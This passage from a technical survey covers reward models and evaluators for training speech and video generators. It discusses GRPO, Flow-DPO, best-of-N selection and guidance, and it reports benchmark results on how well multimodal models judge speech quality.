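- **Generative models** hear both clips, compare them in writing on the same four qualities, and give each a score from 1 to 10.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the example descriptions and comparisons for the second and third kinds. The accuracy figures below are first for all six speech collections, then for the one the models had not trained on.

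| Model | All collections | Unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry loss | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| Scalar, regression | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| Semi-scalar, Bradley–Terry loss | 78.8% | 75.7% |
| Semi-scalar, regression | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Generative, trained on written examples | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| Generative, after reinforcement learning | 77.6% | 73.1% |

The simplest design, the scalar model with the Bradley–Terry loss, did best overall and stayed above 74% on every collection. It produces one number per clip instead of several sentences, so it should take less compute to run during training. The semi-scalar model did better on singing (78.2% against 74.8%), so written descriptions may still help with some material. Developers can also read the descriptions when a score looks wrong.

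All the models did poorly on pairs with similar mean opinion scores. When Cao and colleagues sorted the pairs in each collection by the difference in their scores, even the best model got at least 40% of the closest group wrong. Some of these errors probably come from noisy labels, as Fan and Williamson concluded about their own score-derived pairs, but the weakness matters for training a generator whatever its cause.

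Cao and colleagues tried to improve the generative model by changing its reward during reinforcement learning. To the usual reward for a correct choice, they added a bonus for getting a close pair right, which shrank to zero as the quality gap widened. They also added a penalty for errors, near zero for close pairs and largest for obvious ones. Accuracy on unseen pairs no more than half a point apart rose from 57.2% to 58.9% with one training algorithm and from 57.5% to 59.4% with another, which is still fairly close to guessing.

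### Scoring speech against a human recording

Most speech reward models score a clip without a human reading of the sentence to compare it with. For Audio8-TTS, Cai and colleagues trained a critic that compares each synthetic clip with a human recording of the same sentence in the same voice. This keeps the critic from rewarding a clip just because the voice is pleasant or the sentence is easier.

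A blind listening study first compared six open-source speech systems, all copying the same voices and reading the same sentences. The results ranked the systems by quality, with the human recordings at the top. Four systems supplied clips for training the critic, and the other two were held back to test it.

The critic passes both recordings through WavLM, a pretrained speech model whose parameters stay fixed, and adds measurements of pitch, energy and voicing. It aligns the two recordings in time and calculates a distance *d* between them. The score is −30 tanh(*d*/30), so it is 0 for a perfect match and never falls below −30. Only the last part of the critic, about three million parameters, needs training.

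Cai and colleagues trained the critic with several losses. One makes the scores of different systems follow the order from the listening study. Another uses altered copies of each clip, in which the pauses get shorter and finally disappear, and requires the score to fall at each step. A third is meant to stop the critic from recognising which system made a clip. It pushes the systems' scores together once all the pauses are gone, on the assumption that any remaining difference reflects the systems' identity and not their quality. A further penalty discourages scores that can be predicted from a clip's length or loudness.

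On 5,600 new combinations of sentence and voice, the critic's scores put the four training systems in the same order as listeners had. The critic also ranked the two systems held back for testing where the listening study had. These results are encouraging, but they don't test whether the critic can choose between clips from the same system. Its only direct training signal for that task was that removing pauses is bad. The third loss may also erase real differences, since a system can have better intonation even with its pauses removed.

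The design also limits developers to training on sentences that have a matching human recording. A lively reading could score poorly because the human speaker happened to read the sentence calmly.

### Learning from video without asking people

The reward models so far have mostly started from models built to understand pictures or sound. *GT-SVJ* (Shekhar, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) instead started from a video generator, CogVideoX, on the theory that a model able to produce movement must have learned a good deal about how movement should look.

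They trained it in two stages. In the first, the model learned to give real videos low "energy" and faulty videos high energy. The loss is the average energy of the real videos minus that of the faulty ones, plus a term that keeps the energies from growing without limit. Using only generated videos as the faulty examples would have been too easy, because the model could learn superficial signs that a clip was synthetic. The team therefore also damaged real videos in five ways:

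- shuffling some of the frames
- replacing frames with copies of the ones before them
- adding noise to part of the clip
- swapping a region of the picture between two moments
- swapping two stretches of the clip

The first stage needs no human labels. In the second, Shekhar and colleagues trained the model on 30,400 human-annotated examples, about a sixth as many as VideoReward used. The table gives accuracy with ties excluded, and includes VisionReward, an older and much larger reward model trained on about two million examples.

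| Reward model | GenAI-Bench | MonteBench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 62.3% | 73.6% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 72.1% | 67.6% |
| GT-SVJ | 75.2% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| GT-SVJ without the first stage | 59.1% | 73.6% | 63.2% |
| GT-SVJ without random shortening of clips | 62.4% | 76.1% | 65.4% |

The first stage improved accuracy by between 4 and 16 points. Shekhar and colleagues also cut some training clips to random lengths, a much simpler step that made almost as much difference on GenAI-Bench, where accuracy fell by nearly 13 points without it. The benchmark's clips are only two seconds long, so the model probably needed short videos in its training. GT-SVJ also trails VideoReward by five points on VideoGen-RewardBench, which has the newest videos of the three benchmarks. VideoReward may have some advantage there, since the same group collected its training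 labels and the benchmark's. Li and colleagues' test of rearranged clips would have been a good check on whether GT-SVJ is really better at following events over time, but they did not include it.

A reward model that starts from a generator can also score the compressed latent without decoding it into pixels. *VELR* (2026) uses several small reward models that score latents, instead of a large one that needs the finished video. This cut memory use to as little as 12.4% of the usual amount for a training method that passes the reward's gradient back into the generator.

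Researchers can also train a reward model without any human preferences, by pairing original videos with damaged ones. Li and colleagues made 160,000 such pairs by rearranging frames, changing a detail in the prompt, using fewer noise-removal steps or switching to a weaker generator. They always labelled the original as better, and people agreed 96% of the time in a check of 360 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs, from the same base model as VideoReward, beat VideoReward by 3.8 points on preference pairs from VBench-2.0. Training VideoReward further on the new pairs raised its accuracy on VBench-2.0 from 56.3% to 63.5%.

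A model trained on these pairs can learn to recognise only the faults that someone thought to create. The pairs contain no information about which of two competent videos people would enjoy more, so the gains from combining them with human labels are probably more useful to a developer than those from using them alone.

### Judging sound and picture together

When a generator produces video with sound, developers can combine existing measures of picture quality, sound quality and synchronisation into one reward. Huang and colleagues argue that this misses whether the clip makes sense as a whole. A clip can be well synchronised but show the wrong event, or have beautiful pictures but music that doesn't suit the mood, and the separate measures might not detect either problem.

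They tested this on 1,150 pairs that people had judged. Seven representative measures each agreed with people between 50% and 57% of the time. Letting the measures vote gave 55.5% agreement, and averaging their standardised scores gave 58.7%. Both methods weighted every measure equally, though. Weights fitted to human choices might have done better, and would have made a fairer comparison with a reward model trained on such choices.

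Huang and colleagues collected those choices in VAPref-10K, a set of about 10,300 comparisons. To get realistic prompts, they took 10,173 clips from online videos, films and television, then used one model to describe each clip and another to rewrite the descriptions as prompts. About 9,000 prompts remained after filtering. Annotators watched two generated clips, chose the better one and marked which qualities had decided their choice.

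The team used this data to train VA-Judger from Qwen3-Omni, an open model that takes in video and sound. VA-Judger writes a comparison of two clips and scores each from 1 to 10 on five qualities: match to the prompt, consistency between sound and picture, sound quality, picture quality, and completeness. In the last stage of training, half the reward was for choosing the same clip as the annotator, and half was for giving that clip the higher score on the qualities the annotator had marked. A correct choice with the wrong scores therefore earned only part of the reward.

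| Evaluator | Easy pairs | Close pairs, familiar generators | Unseen generators | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised average of seven measures | 67.0% | 58.0% | 52.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni before training | 63.3% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| VA-Judger | 76.3% | 66.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

VA-Judger clearly improves on both, but its choices still differ from people's on about a third of close pairs. CLAP, which only measures whether the sound matches the text, picked the clip people preferred in 66.2% of the pairs from unseen generators, slightly more often than VA-Judger did. This complicates the case against separate measures, although CLAP was near chance on the other two groups and so isn't a good general evaluator. It may have done well on the unseen generators because these commercial systems all make good pictures, and the sound often decides which clip people prefer.

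Because VA-Judger compares clips in pairs, using it as a reward takes more evaluations than using a model that scores clips one at a time. For each prompt, the generator LTX-2 made eight clips, and VA-Judger compared all 28 possible pairs, where the other kind of model would have needed eight evaluations. Huang and colleagues averaged each clip's scores over its seven comparisons. They used the sound-quality score to train the part of the generator that makes sound, the picture-quality score to train the part that makes video, and the average of the other three scores to train both.

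The version of LTX-2 trained with VA-Judger came first on 17 of 20 automatic measures. It was weak on synchronisation, scoring 0.592 (lower is better), while a rival version trained on that synchronisation measure scored 0.226. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rival had learned to exploit the measure. That may be true, but the original LTX-2 scored 0.430 without being trained on the measure, so VA-Judger's reward appears to have made synchronisation somewhat worse.

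## Training the generator against the reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they have to decide how hard to push the generator towards high scores. They also have to choose whether to train the generator on clips it makes as it trains (online) or on a fixed set of pairs (offline).

### The objective

Liu and colleagues derive all of their methods from one objective. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

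average reward − *β* × KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)

Here *p* is the generator in training and *p*₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started as. The reward term favours whatever scores highest, and the KL term measures drift from the starting model. The KL term is the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the clips the new generator makes, so it is zero while the two models agree. If a typical clip has become twice as probable, the term is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. *β* sets how strongly the drift is penalised.

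This objective has an exact solution, in which each clip's new probability is proportional to

*p*₀ × exp(reward / *β*)

Suppose a generator makes four readings of the train sentence equally often, and they score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With *β* = 1, the best reading's share rises from 25% to 34%. With *β* = 0.1, it rises to 94%, and the generator loses nearly all its variety.

The formula multiplies by *p*₀, so a clip that the starting model would never make stays impossible, however well it would score. This is one reason to do supervised fine-tuning first. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuning to remove the worst failures and widen the range of clips that reinforcement learning can explore.

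Nobody can compute the exact solution for a real generator, because that would require summing over every possible clip. The algorithms below approximate the solution.

### GRPO step by step

GRPO compares the clips in a group by turning each score into an advantage, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The four readings above have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4.

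Every token in a clip normally gets that clip's advantage, *A*. For each token, the trainer computes the ratio *ρ* between its probability now and its probability when the generator made the clip. It then adjusts the generator to increase the average of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

minus the KL penalty. The clip function holds the ratio within a narrow range. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), which trains a speech generator this way, sets *ε* to 0.2. If a token in the best reading had a probability of 10%, raising it beyond 12% brings no further gain. For a token in the worst reading, the gain stops at 8%. This keeps the steps small, which is sensible because the scores belong to clips from a slightly older version of the generator. After a few updates, the generator makes a new group and the process repeats.

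If a reading is excellent apart from one mangled word, giving every token the same advantage reinforces the mangled word too. *M5-TTS* (2026) addresses this by finding which characters a speech recogniser got wrong, tracing them to the matching audio frames and giving those frames their own advantage. It scores voice similarity and pauses for the whole clip, and normalises these two scores separately before adding them so that the one with the larger spread doesn't dominate. Each batch has 256 clips, eight for each of 32 prompts.

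Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback. Suppose that four readings of another sentence score 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.56. Their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the best and worst readings get the same push as before, even though the differences may be nothing more than error in the reward model. Developers have found several ways around this:

- Fish Audio's speech generator S2 skips the division, which leaves advantages of −0.01, 0, 0 and 0.01, as the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) explains.
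- The *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) keeps the division but discards any group with a standard deviation below 0.02, which would include this one.
- *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and never by less than 0.1.

Developers also differ in how much they rely on the KL penalty. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on a talking-avatar generator, uses it to protect abilities learned earlier. StepAudio 3 Gen uses a small penalty and relies mainly on clipping, and Xue and colleagues leave the penalty out. The coefficients (0.01 in M5-TTS, 0.0001 in Kandinsky) aren't comparable, because they depend on the scale of the rewards and on how each system measures drift from the reference model.

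### A worked system: Fish Audio S2

Fish Audio's S2, an open-source system from March 2026, divides the work between a large and a small network, much as Audio8-TTS does. The large network is a language model with four billion parameters. Generators of this kind sometimes invent or skip words or drift from the speaker's voice, so Fish Audio added a reinforcement learning stage to reduce these faults.

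The reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

- **Accuracy:** A speech recogniser transcribes the clip, including who is speaking and vocal events such as laughter. The score uses its confidence in each token, which gives a finer signal than a count of errors. A wrong speaker label costs much more than an ordinary mistake, and a missed vocal instruction also costs extra.
- **Sound quality:** A model trained on human quality labels penalises noise and artefacts.
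- **Voice similarity:** A separate voiceprint model compares the clip with the reference recording.

(The recogniser and the quality model had already filtered S2's training data.)

Fish Audio chose a variant of GRPO because audio sequences are very long, and keeping PPO's additional model, called a value model, in memory would have taken too much space. Without a value model to distinguish good stretches of a clip from bad ones, credit assignment is crude, as described above.

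The team saved more memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The KL penalty compares the new model's probabilities with the starting model's. To compute the starting model's probabilities, S2's trainer swaps in a saved copy of the add-ons, so it doesn't have to hold a second full model. The reward models run separately from the main training machine, so that machine doesn't sit idle while they score clips.

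A weighted sum can let strengths make up for faults, so a clip with several wrong words may still earn a fair score if the voice matches and the sound is clean. StepAudio 3 Gen multiplies its scores instead. One model writes a description of the clip, and a language model rates from 0 to 100 how well the description fits the user's instruction. The rating is averaged over four attempts, divided by 100 and multiplied by exp(−3*e*), where *e* is the recognition error rate. A clip rated 80 earns 0.80 with no errors, 0.59 with 10% errors, 0.33 with 30% and nothing above 50%. This reward needs no listeners during training, but anything missing from the written description, such as an oddly placed pause, can't affect the rating.

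When the prompt contains no vocal instructions, none of S2's three scores directly rewards natural intonation. *EmphTTS* (2026) cites earlier work in which transcription-based rewards made speech monotone, and adds a reward for emphasis to prevent this.

Training against almost any reward raises that reward, so the steady rise in total reward that Fish Audio cites is weak evidence that its reward design works. S2 has low error rates on standard tests (0.99% for English on Seed-TTS-Eval), but pretraining and fine-tuning also contributed to those.

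### Flow-DPO: training a video generator on fixed pairs

Most video generators remove noise instead of choosing tokens, so they have no token probabilities for a trainer to raise or lower. Liu and colleagues adapted DPO to such models, starting from the exact solution above. Rearranging it expresses a clip's reward through the two generators:

reward = *β* log(*p*/*p*₀) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

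The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both clips in a pair have the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The resulting formula for the probability of the raters' choice contains the new generator and the starting model but no reward model. Training can maximise that probability directly, as in any form of DPO.

For a flow-matching generator, log *p* is hard to compute, so Flow-DPO uses prediction error in its place. The trainer mixes a clip with noise in a proportion *t*, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the generator predicts the direction from the clip to the noise. Let *d* be the generator's squared error minus the starting model's squared error on the same noisy clip. A negative *d* means that the generator now predicts that clip better than it did at the start. The loss for a pair is

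−log *σ*(−(*β*/2) × (*d* of the chosen clip − *d* of the rejected clip))

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). Liu and colleagues set *β* to 500. If the error has fallen by 0.002 on the chosen clip and risen by 0.002 on the rejected one, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31.

A strict derivation replaces *β* with *β*(1 − *t*)², which falls to 1% of *β* at *t* = 0.9, so the tie to the starting model nearly disappears at high noise levels. Liu and colleagues found that training with this weight concentrated on those levels and exploited the reward model. They got better results with a constant *β*, even though the derivation doesn't support it. They suggest that changing the weight across noise levels makes training uneven, because the same network has to handle all of them.

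They compared both versions with two simpler methods. Supervised fine-tuning imitates only the chosen clips. Flow-RWR (reward-weighted regression) imitates all the clips but weights each by exp(reward), so a clip that scores one point higher counts 2.7 times as much. Neither method pushes the generator away from bad clips.

The test used an in-house generator with one billion parameters. VideoReward relabelled the training pairs using the average of its scores for picture, motion and prompt match. The first three columns of results show how often VideoReward scored the new generator's video above the original's on prompts from the VideoGen-Eval collection. The last column gives the total score on VBench, an automatic benchmark that doesn't use VideoReward.

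| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50% | 50% | 50% | 83.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61% | 76% | 46% | 82.3 |
| Flow-RWR | 59% | 70% | 48% | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, time-dependent *β* | 88% | 91% | 28% | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant *β* | 91% | 81% | 68% | 83.4 |

Constant *β* was the only setting that improved all three qualities. The time-dependent version won more often on motion but did much worse at following the prompt. The win rates are probably too high for every method, because VideoReward both labeled the training data and judged the results. On VBench, the best version scored only 0.2 points higher than the original generator, and the other methods scored lower than the original.

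Liu and colleagues also had people compare Flow-DPO's videos with the original generator's, using the same starting noise for both. Two annotators judged each sample, and a third settled disagreements. They report that the results confirmed Flow-DPO's improvement over the original, but the ranking of the four methods still depends on automatic scores.

When the team trained on prompt match alone, constant *β* again did best, with a win rate of 65% on VideoGen-Eval and 85% on harder prompts. The gap suggests that ordinary prompts leave little room to improve prompt match. All these runs used LoRA, because training every weight tended to damage the generator.

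DPO can be used without expensive human labels, although it has a reputation for needing them and EmphTTS gives their cost as a reason to prefer GRPO. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that speech researchers often rank the clips in a pair by recognition accuracy or voice similarity instead. It also covers KTO, a related method that learns from labels on single clips, which would suit pass/fail judgments like those Lian and colleagues collected.

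More basically, fixed pairs may not contain the mistakes that the generator makes now. In online DPO, the current generator makes new pairs during training and an evaluator labels them. Zhang and colleagues compared online DPO with offline DPO, which uses fixed pairs, on a small speech generator, using the same trained judge to label the pairs. Listeners rated the offline version 0.21 points (±0.12) more natural than the original, and the online version 0.25 points (±0.09). Text accuracy was 91% offline and 90% online. The experiment therefore gives little reason to generate pairs online, at least for a first round of tuning.

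### Online reinforcement learning for video

To use GRPO on a video generator, developers need a probability for each sampling step. An ordinary flow-matching model doesn't provide one, because a given starting noise always leads to the same clip. The adaptations Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO add fresh noise during sampling, so each step becomes a random draw with a probability the trainer can calculate. In theory, this doesn't change the overall distribution of clips. *GROW* (2026) notes that researchers have also applied Flow-GRPO to speech generators.

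Xue and colleagues reduced the computation by adding noise at only one step for each prompt. They trained an in-house generator with four reward models, one each for the video's overall look, the look of single frames, motion and prompt match. In good-same-bad comparisons by human artists, the generator improved by 31%. Picture and motion improved a lot, but prompt match improved only modestly. The team attributes this to the limited accuracy of its prompt-match reward model. If that is right, a better algorithm would not have helped much.

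Kandinsky 6.0 Video, from October 2026, generates video and sound together, and its training doesn't use the probabilities of individual generation steps. For each prompt, the larger version generates ten five-second clips, each from different starting noise. The trainer then adds noise to the finished clips and adjusts the generator to reconstruct high-scoring clips more closely and move away from low-scoring ones. This method resembles Flow-DPO but uses a score between 0 and 1 instead of a chosen or rejected label.

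Eight rewards cover picture, sound and synchronisation. The picture rewards train the video part of the generator, the sound rewards train the audio part, and the synchronisation rewards train both. The lip-sync reward also depends on intelligibility, so a clip with perfect lip movements but unrecognisable speech receives only half the reward.

The share of misrecognised words fell from 23.5% to 12.4% on 64 held-out prompts, as measured with Whisper, a speech recogniser that also supplied one of the rewards. On a public set of 100 sentences, it fell from 25.1% to 18.0%, a relative drop of 28% compared with 47% on the first test. The improvement is probably real, but the first result seems to overstate it. If Whisper also transcribed the public sentences, some of the smaller gain could also come from pronunciations that Whisper happens to transcribe well.

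The Kandinsky team kept the version of the generator with the highest total reward averaged over five rounds, rather than the last version. Averaging avoids choosing a version because of one chance high score. The choice still depends on the reward models, so it doesn't protect against their errors.

Online training can also serve narrower aims. The *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026) uses GRPO to make faces and bodies move more naturally and stores the changes in a LoRA adapter separate from the base model. Li and colleagues describe VANS, which trains a captioning model and a video generator together on a shared reward so that the captions are accurate and easy to turn into video.

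Generating the clips takes the most compute. Ten Kandinsky clips at 20 noise-removal steps each require 200 steps for a single prompt, before any scoring. GROW, a method for speech generators that combine token-by-token prediction with noise removal, trained 2.9 times as fast as a GRPO baseline, but only 1.1 times as fast when both used the same number of noise-removal steps. Most of the speedup came from using 10 steps instead of 32 for the training clips, which made little difference to the final quality. Other developers could try the same change before adopting a new algorithm.

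Rewards early in training can be a misleading basis for comparing methods. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared RPO, a method that needs less compute, with Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO over 50 training steps on the video generator Wan2.2. Flow-GRPO's reward collapsed at first, then recovered, and overtook RPO's with a larger training budget. The paper also warns that training rewards are measured on clips made with an altered sampling process, while users get clips made with the ordinary one. Developers should therefore score ordinary clips as well.

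A different approach passes the reward model's gradient back into the generator. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this for ByteDance's image and video generators. The gradient indicates how to change each part of a clip, which is much more information than a single score. However, training then requires backpropagating through the decoder as well as the reward model. Liu and colleagues note that, with a large video decoder and a vision-language reward model, this exceeds the memory of existing GPU setups without special engineering.

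### Using an evaluator without reinforcement learning

**Filtering training data** is the simplest alternative. The StepAudio team used predictors of recording quality, enjoyment and singing quality, and a measure of voice similarity, to choose synthetic singing clips for fine-tuning. The Kandinsky team used a learned quality score to select footage for its upscaling model, and added separate checks for ripples and compression artefacts. But filtering can't teach the generator to avoid mistakes that appear only in its own output.

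**Guidance** uses the evaluator while the generator is making a clip. Liu and colleagues' version, Flow-NRG, changes the predicted direction *v* at each step to

*v* − *w* × *t*/(1 − *t*) × the gradient of the reward

where *w* sets the strength. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is 9 at *t* = 0.9 and about 0.1 at *t* = 0.1, so guidance has most of its effect early, while the clip is mostly noise. The reward model therefore has to judge very noisy latents. The team trained a small one on preference pairs, adding the same noise to both clips and assuming that this would not change which was better. When they guided for motion, VideoReward preferred the guided clips 74.6% of the time. With a reward model trained only on clean latents, the figure was 38.6%, worse than no guidance.

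Users can change the balance between qualities without retraining. With all the weight on prompt match, the win rate was 70% for prompt match and 46% for motion. With the weight split between picture and motion, it was 27% for prompt match and 93% for motion. With 80% of the weight on prompt match and 10% each on picture and motion, all three win rates were above 60%. These win rates are again based on VideoReward's own scores.

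**Best-of-*N* selection** generates several clips and keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni to generate 100 clips for each text in a set of difficult and mixed-language texts. Listeners then compared the clip the evaluator scored highest with a random clip from the same 100.

| Evaluator | Favourite won | Tie | Random clip won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative reward model | 43.0% | 26.8% | 30.2% |
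| Bradley–Terry reward model | 39.5% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

Leaving out ties, the top-scoring clips won 59% and 55% of the time, a modest gain from choosing among 100 clips. Many of the clips may have sounded about equally good, and listeners often disagree about close pairs. The top-scoring clip out of 100 also tends to be one that the evaluator has scored too high.

Developers can also choose among clips before they are finished. Wu and colleagues start several clips from different noise, score them during generation, and continue only with the most promising. Because the evaluator has to run many times, they use a simpler one that scores each clip without a reference image.

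### Choosing a method

| Method | Main cost | Stability | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data | One evaluation per training clip | High | None, given an evaluator |
| Best-of-*N* | *N* clips for each one delivered | High, since the generator doesn't change | None, given an evaluator |
| Guidance | A reward gradient at each sampling step | Sensitive to strength and weights | Pairs to train a reward model for noisy clips |
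| DPO on fixed pairs | Training on stored clips | Good with constant *β* and LoRA | Pairs, preferably from the current generator |
| GRPO and other online methods | New clips and scores throughout training | Lowest; early collapse is possible | Prompts, plus new human labels when the reward model goes out of date |

Best-of-*N* is a good first test for a developer who already has an evaluator. It takes no training, and a small listening test will show whether people prefer the high-scoring clips. If they don't, training the generator on the same scores is unlikely to help. As a permanent solution, best-of-*N* suits low-volume work such as a film trailer, where making 20 clips to get one is practical. A service that makes millions of clips would do better to train the generator once. Guidance fits best when users want different things from the same generator.

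DPO on fixed pairs is usually the sensible choice for a first round of training. It doesn't require generating clips during training, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it can achieve most of the gain. Online training is worth the extra computation when the generator's remaining faults don't appear in the stored pairs, or when the goal is something a program can check fairly well, such as intelligible speech.

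Online methods still need human labels. Kandinsky's rewards include VideoAlign, the public release of VideoReward, whose training clips come from generators no newer than September 2024. A developer can check whether a reward model is still accurate by having people compare a few hundred pairs of clips from the current generator and measuring how often the model agrees with them. If accuracy has dropped, new training labels may cost less than another long run against the old reward. At the price Zhang and colleagues estimated for speech, 5,000 new pairs would cost about $3,500.

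## Asking a general-purpose multimodal model to judge

A developer can use an existing multimodal model as a judge without training it for the task, by giving it the clips and instructions for evaluating them. Researchers call this zero-shot judging if the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot judging if it contains some.

### Writing the prompt

To compare two readings of a text, Zhang and colleagues gave each model the text and both clips and asked it to score each clip's naturalness from 1 to 10. The clip with the higher score won. In a longer version of the prompt, they listed things to consider, such as intonation, rhythm and clarity, and asked for an analysis before the scores.

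A program then has to extract the verdict from the answer. Zhang and colleagues required a closing line with the two scores in a fixed format. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studied how to prompt speech judges. It required answers in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the reasoning and one for the choice. The developer also has to decide how to count equal scores and answers that break the format.

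Asking for an analysis before the judgment helps only some models. It raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash from 69.1% to 70.5%, but lowered the accuracy of the small open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 60.6% to 52.9%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the open models are weak at following instructions and at handling several audio clips at once.

The wording of the question matters more. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) put deliberate faults into synthetic speech and had three linguists label 860 clips for ten kinds of fault. When the team asked Gemini 3.5 Flash only whether a clip sounded natural, its verdicts had almost no correlation with mispronounced words (−0.09). The correlation rose to 0.40 when the prompt described all ten kinds of fault, and to 0.49 when the team also added a transcript. For each kind, half of the clips had the fault, so a correlation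 of 0.49 means an accuracy of at most about 74%.

But longer answer forms can make a model's judgments worse. When Bamgbose and colleagues asked for ten separate scores at once, two of the four models gave nearly every clip full marks on nearly every question. Asking about one fault at a time did not reliably fix this.

### One clip or two

Manakul and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio on three collections of rated speech. When the model compared two clips, it picked the better one 70.5%, 70.5% and 65.5% of the time. When it scored each clip alone from 1 to 5, it gave the better clip the higher score only 52.8%, 46.5% and 51.5% of the time, which is about chance.

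Asking a model to compare two clips introduces a bias towards either the first or the second. On English synthetic speech, GPT-4o-Audio chose whichever clip came first in both orders for 33.5% of pairs. When asked which clip was faster, it chose whichever came second in 49.2% of pairs. The bias was stronger when the clips were closer in quality.

Developers should run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the clips, and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This stops either position from having an advantage, but it can't recover a preference that the model didn't detect. It also doubles the number of calls, from 28 to 56 for all pairs in a group of eight clips, and if the clips are close in quality, many comparisons will end in ties.

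Direct comparison also makes judges more sensitive to differences that have nothing to do with quality. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech judges, including untrained versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. All five judges that could compare clips preferred a copy of the same recording played 6 decibels louder, between 54% and 62% of the time. Listeners preferred the louder copy 61% of the time, so people share this weakness. However, the judges preferred happy speech to neutral speech 53% of the time on average, while listeners did so only 41% of the time.

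Huo and colleagues recommend equalising loudness and trimming silence before judging. Reading the judges' explanations is a poor substitute, because they rarely mentioned the change that affected the verdict.

### Joining clips and adding examples

Models often handle several audio attachments badly. Manakul and colleagues tried joining the clips into one file, with a pause or tone between them. They also tried adding examples with the correct answers. The table shows GPT-4o-Audio's accuracy on three of their six tasks, each with about 200 pairs, and the average over all six.

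| Set-up | Same pronunciation? | Which is faster? | Same speaker? | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clips, no examples | 46.0% | 46.9% | 61.5% | 60.2% |
| Separate clips, four examples | 46.5% | 53.6% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Joined clips, no examples | 66.0% | 54.2% | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| Joined clips, four joined examples | 66.5% | 55.3% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| People | 69.5% | 77.8% | 83.0% | 76.2% |

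Most of the improvement came from joining the two clips, which takes almost no extra work. The further gain from adding examples was small and could be partly due to chance, and using six or eight examples instead of four lowered the average.

Examples in the prompt can also make a model less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 2 to 16 examples, its accuracy fell from 60.6% to between 48% and 53%. A prompt that works for one model may therefore fail with another, and a developer needs at least a few hundred labelled pairs to test whether it does.

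### Agreement with listeners on speech

Zhang and colleagues built SpeechJudge-Eval, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs on which all the raters agreed. These are their results from November 2025, using the short prompt. UTMOS is a model trained to predict mean opinion scores.

| Evaluator | Regular speech | Expressive speech | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 59.3% | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| UTMOS | 54.0% | 53.5% | 53.7% |
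| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.5% | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 71.5% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 65.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.0% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 62.0% | 59.7% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 56.3% | 46.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-3n | 49.0% | 47.7% | 48.2% |

The best untrained models clearly beat the older measures, although the comparison is a little unfair to word error rate, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the pairs in which it differed most. With 1,000 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about three points either way, so the order of the top four means little. Even the best model disagreed with unanimous raters on almost a third of the pairs. (A judge trained on human labels does better.)

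Accuracy also differed widely between languages. On regular speech, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 81.6% of pairs when both the reference voice and the text were Chinese, but on only 59.4% when both were English. Some of this gap may be because most of the raters were Mandarin speakers.

Zhang and colleagues also paired 500 recordings of two voice actors with commercial clones of their voices. Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the human recording 50.8% of the time and Kimi-Audio 85.4%. The team assumed, without asking listeners, that the human recording was always more natural. Listeners in VOICE-H often preferred synthetic speech, so Gemini's result may be less of a failure than it looks.

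Tests of newer models suggest that the problem persisted after the 2025 models, though they use different clips and so can't show how much scores on this benchmark would have risen. Gemini 3.1 Pro did little better than guessing on Huang and colleagues' close pairs. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* gives correlations of 0.55 for naturalness and 0.42 for expressiveness between Gemini 3 Pro's ratings of 200 clips and those of professional raters.

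In Bamgbose and colleagues' August 2026 test, Gemini 3.5 Flash was best at noticing errors in individual words. For unnatural intonation, its correlation with the linguists' labels did not exceed 0.12 under any prompt. For audible glitches it reached 0.24, while one score from Audiobox-Aesthetics, a purpose-built quality predictor, reached 0.61. The faults were deliberate, so natural ones may be harder to notice. None of these speech tests includes the newer Gemini 4 models, which may do better.

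### Ranking whole systems

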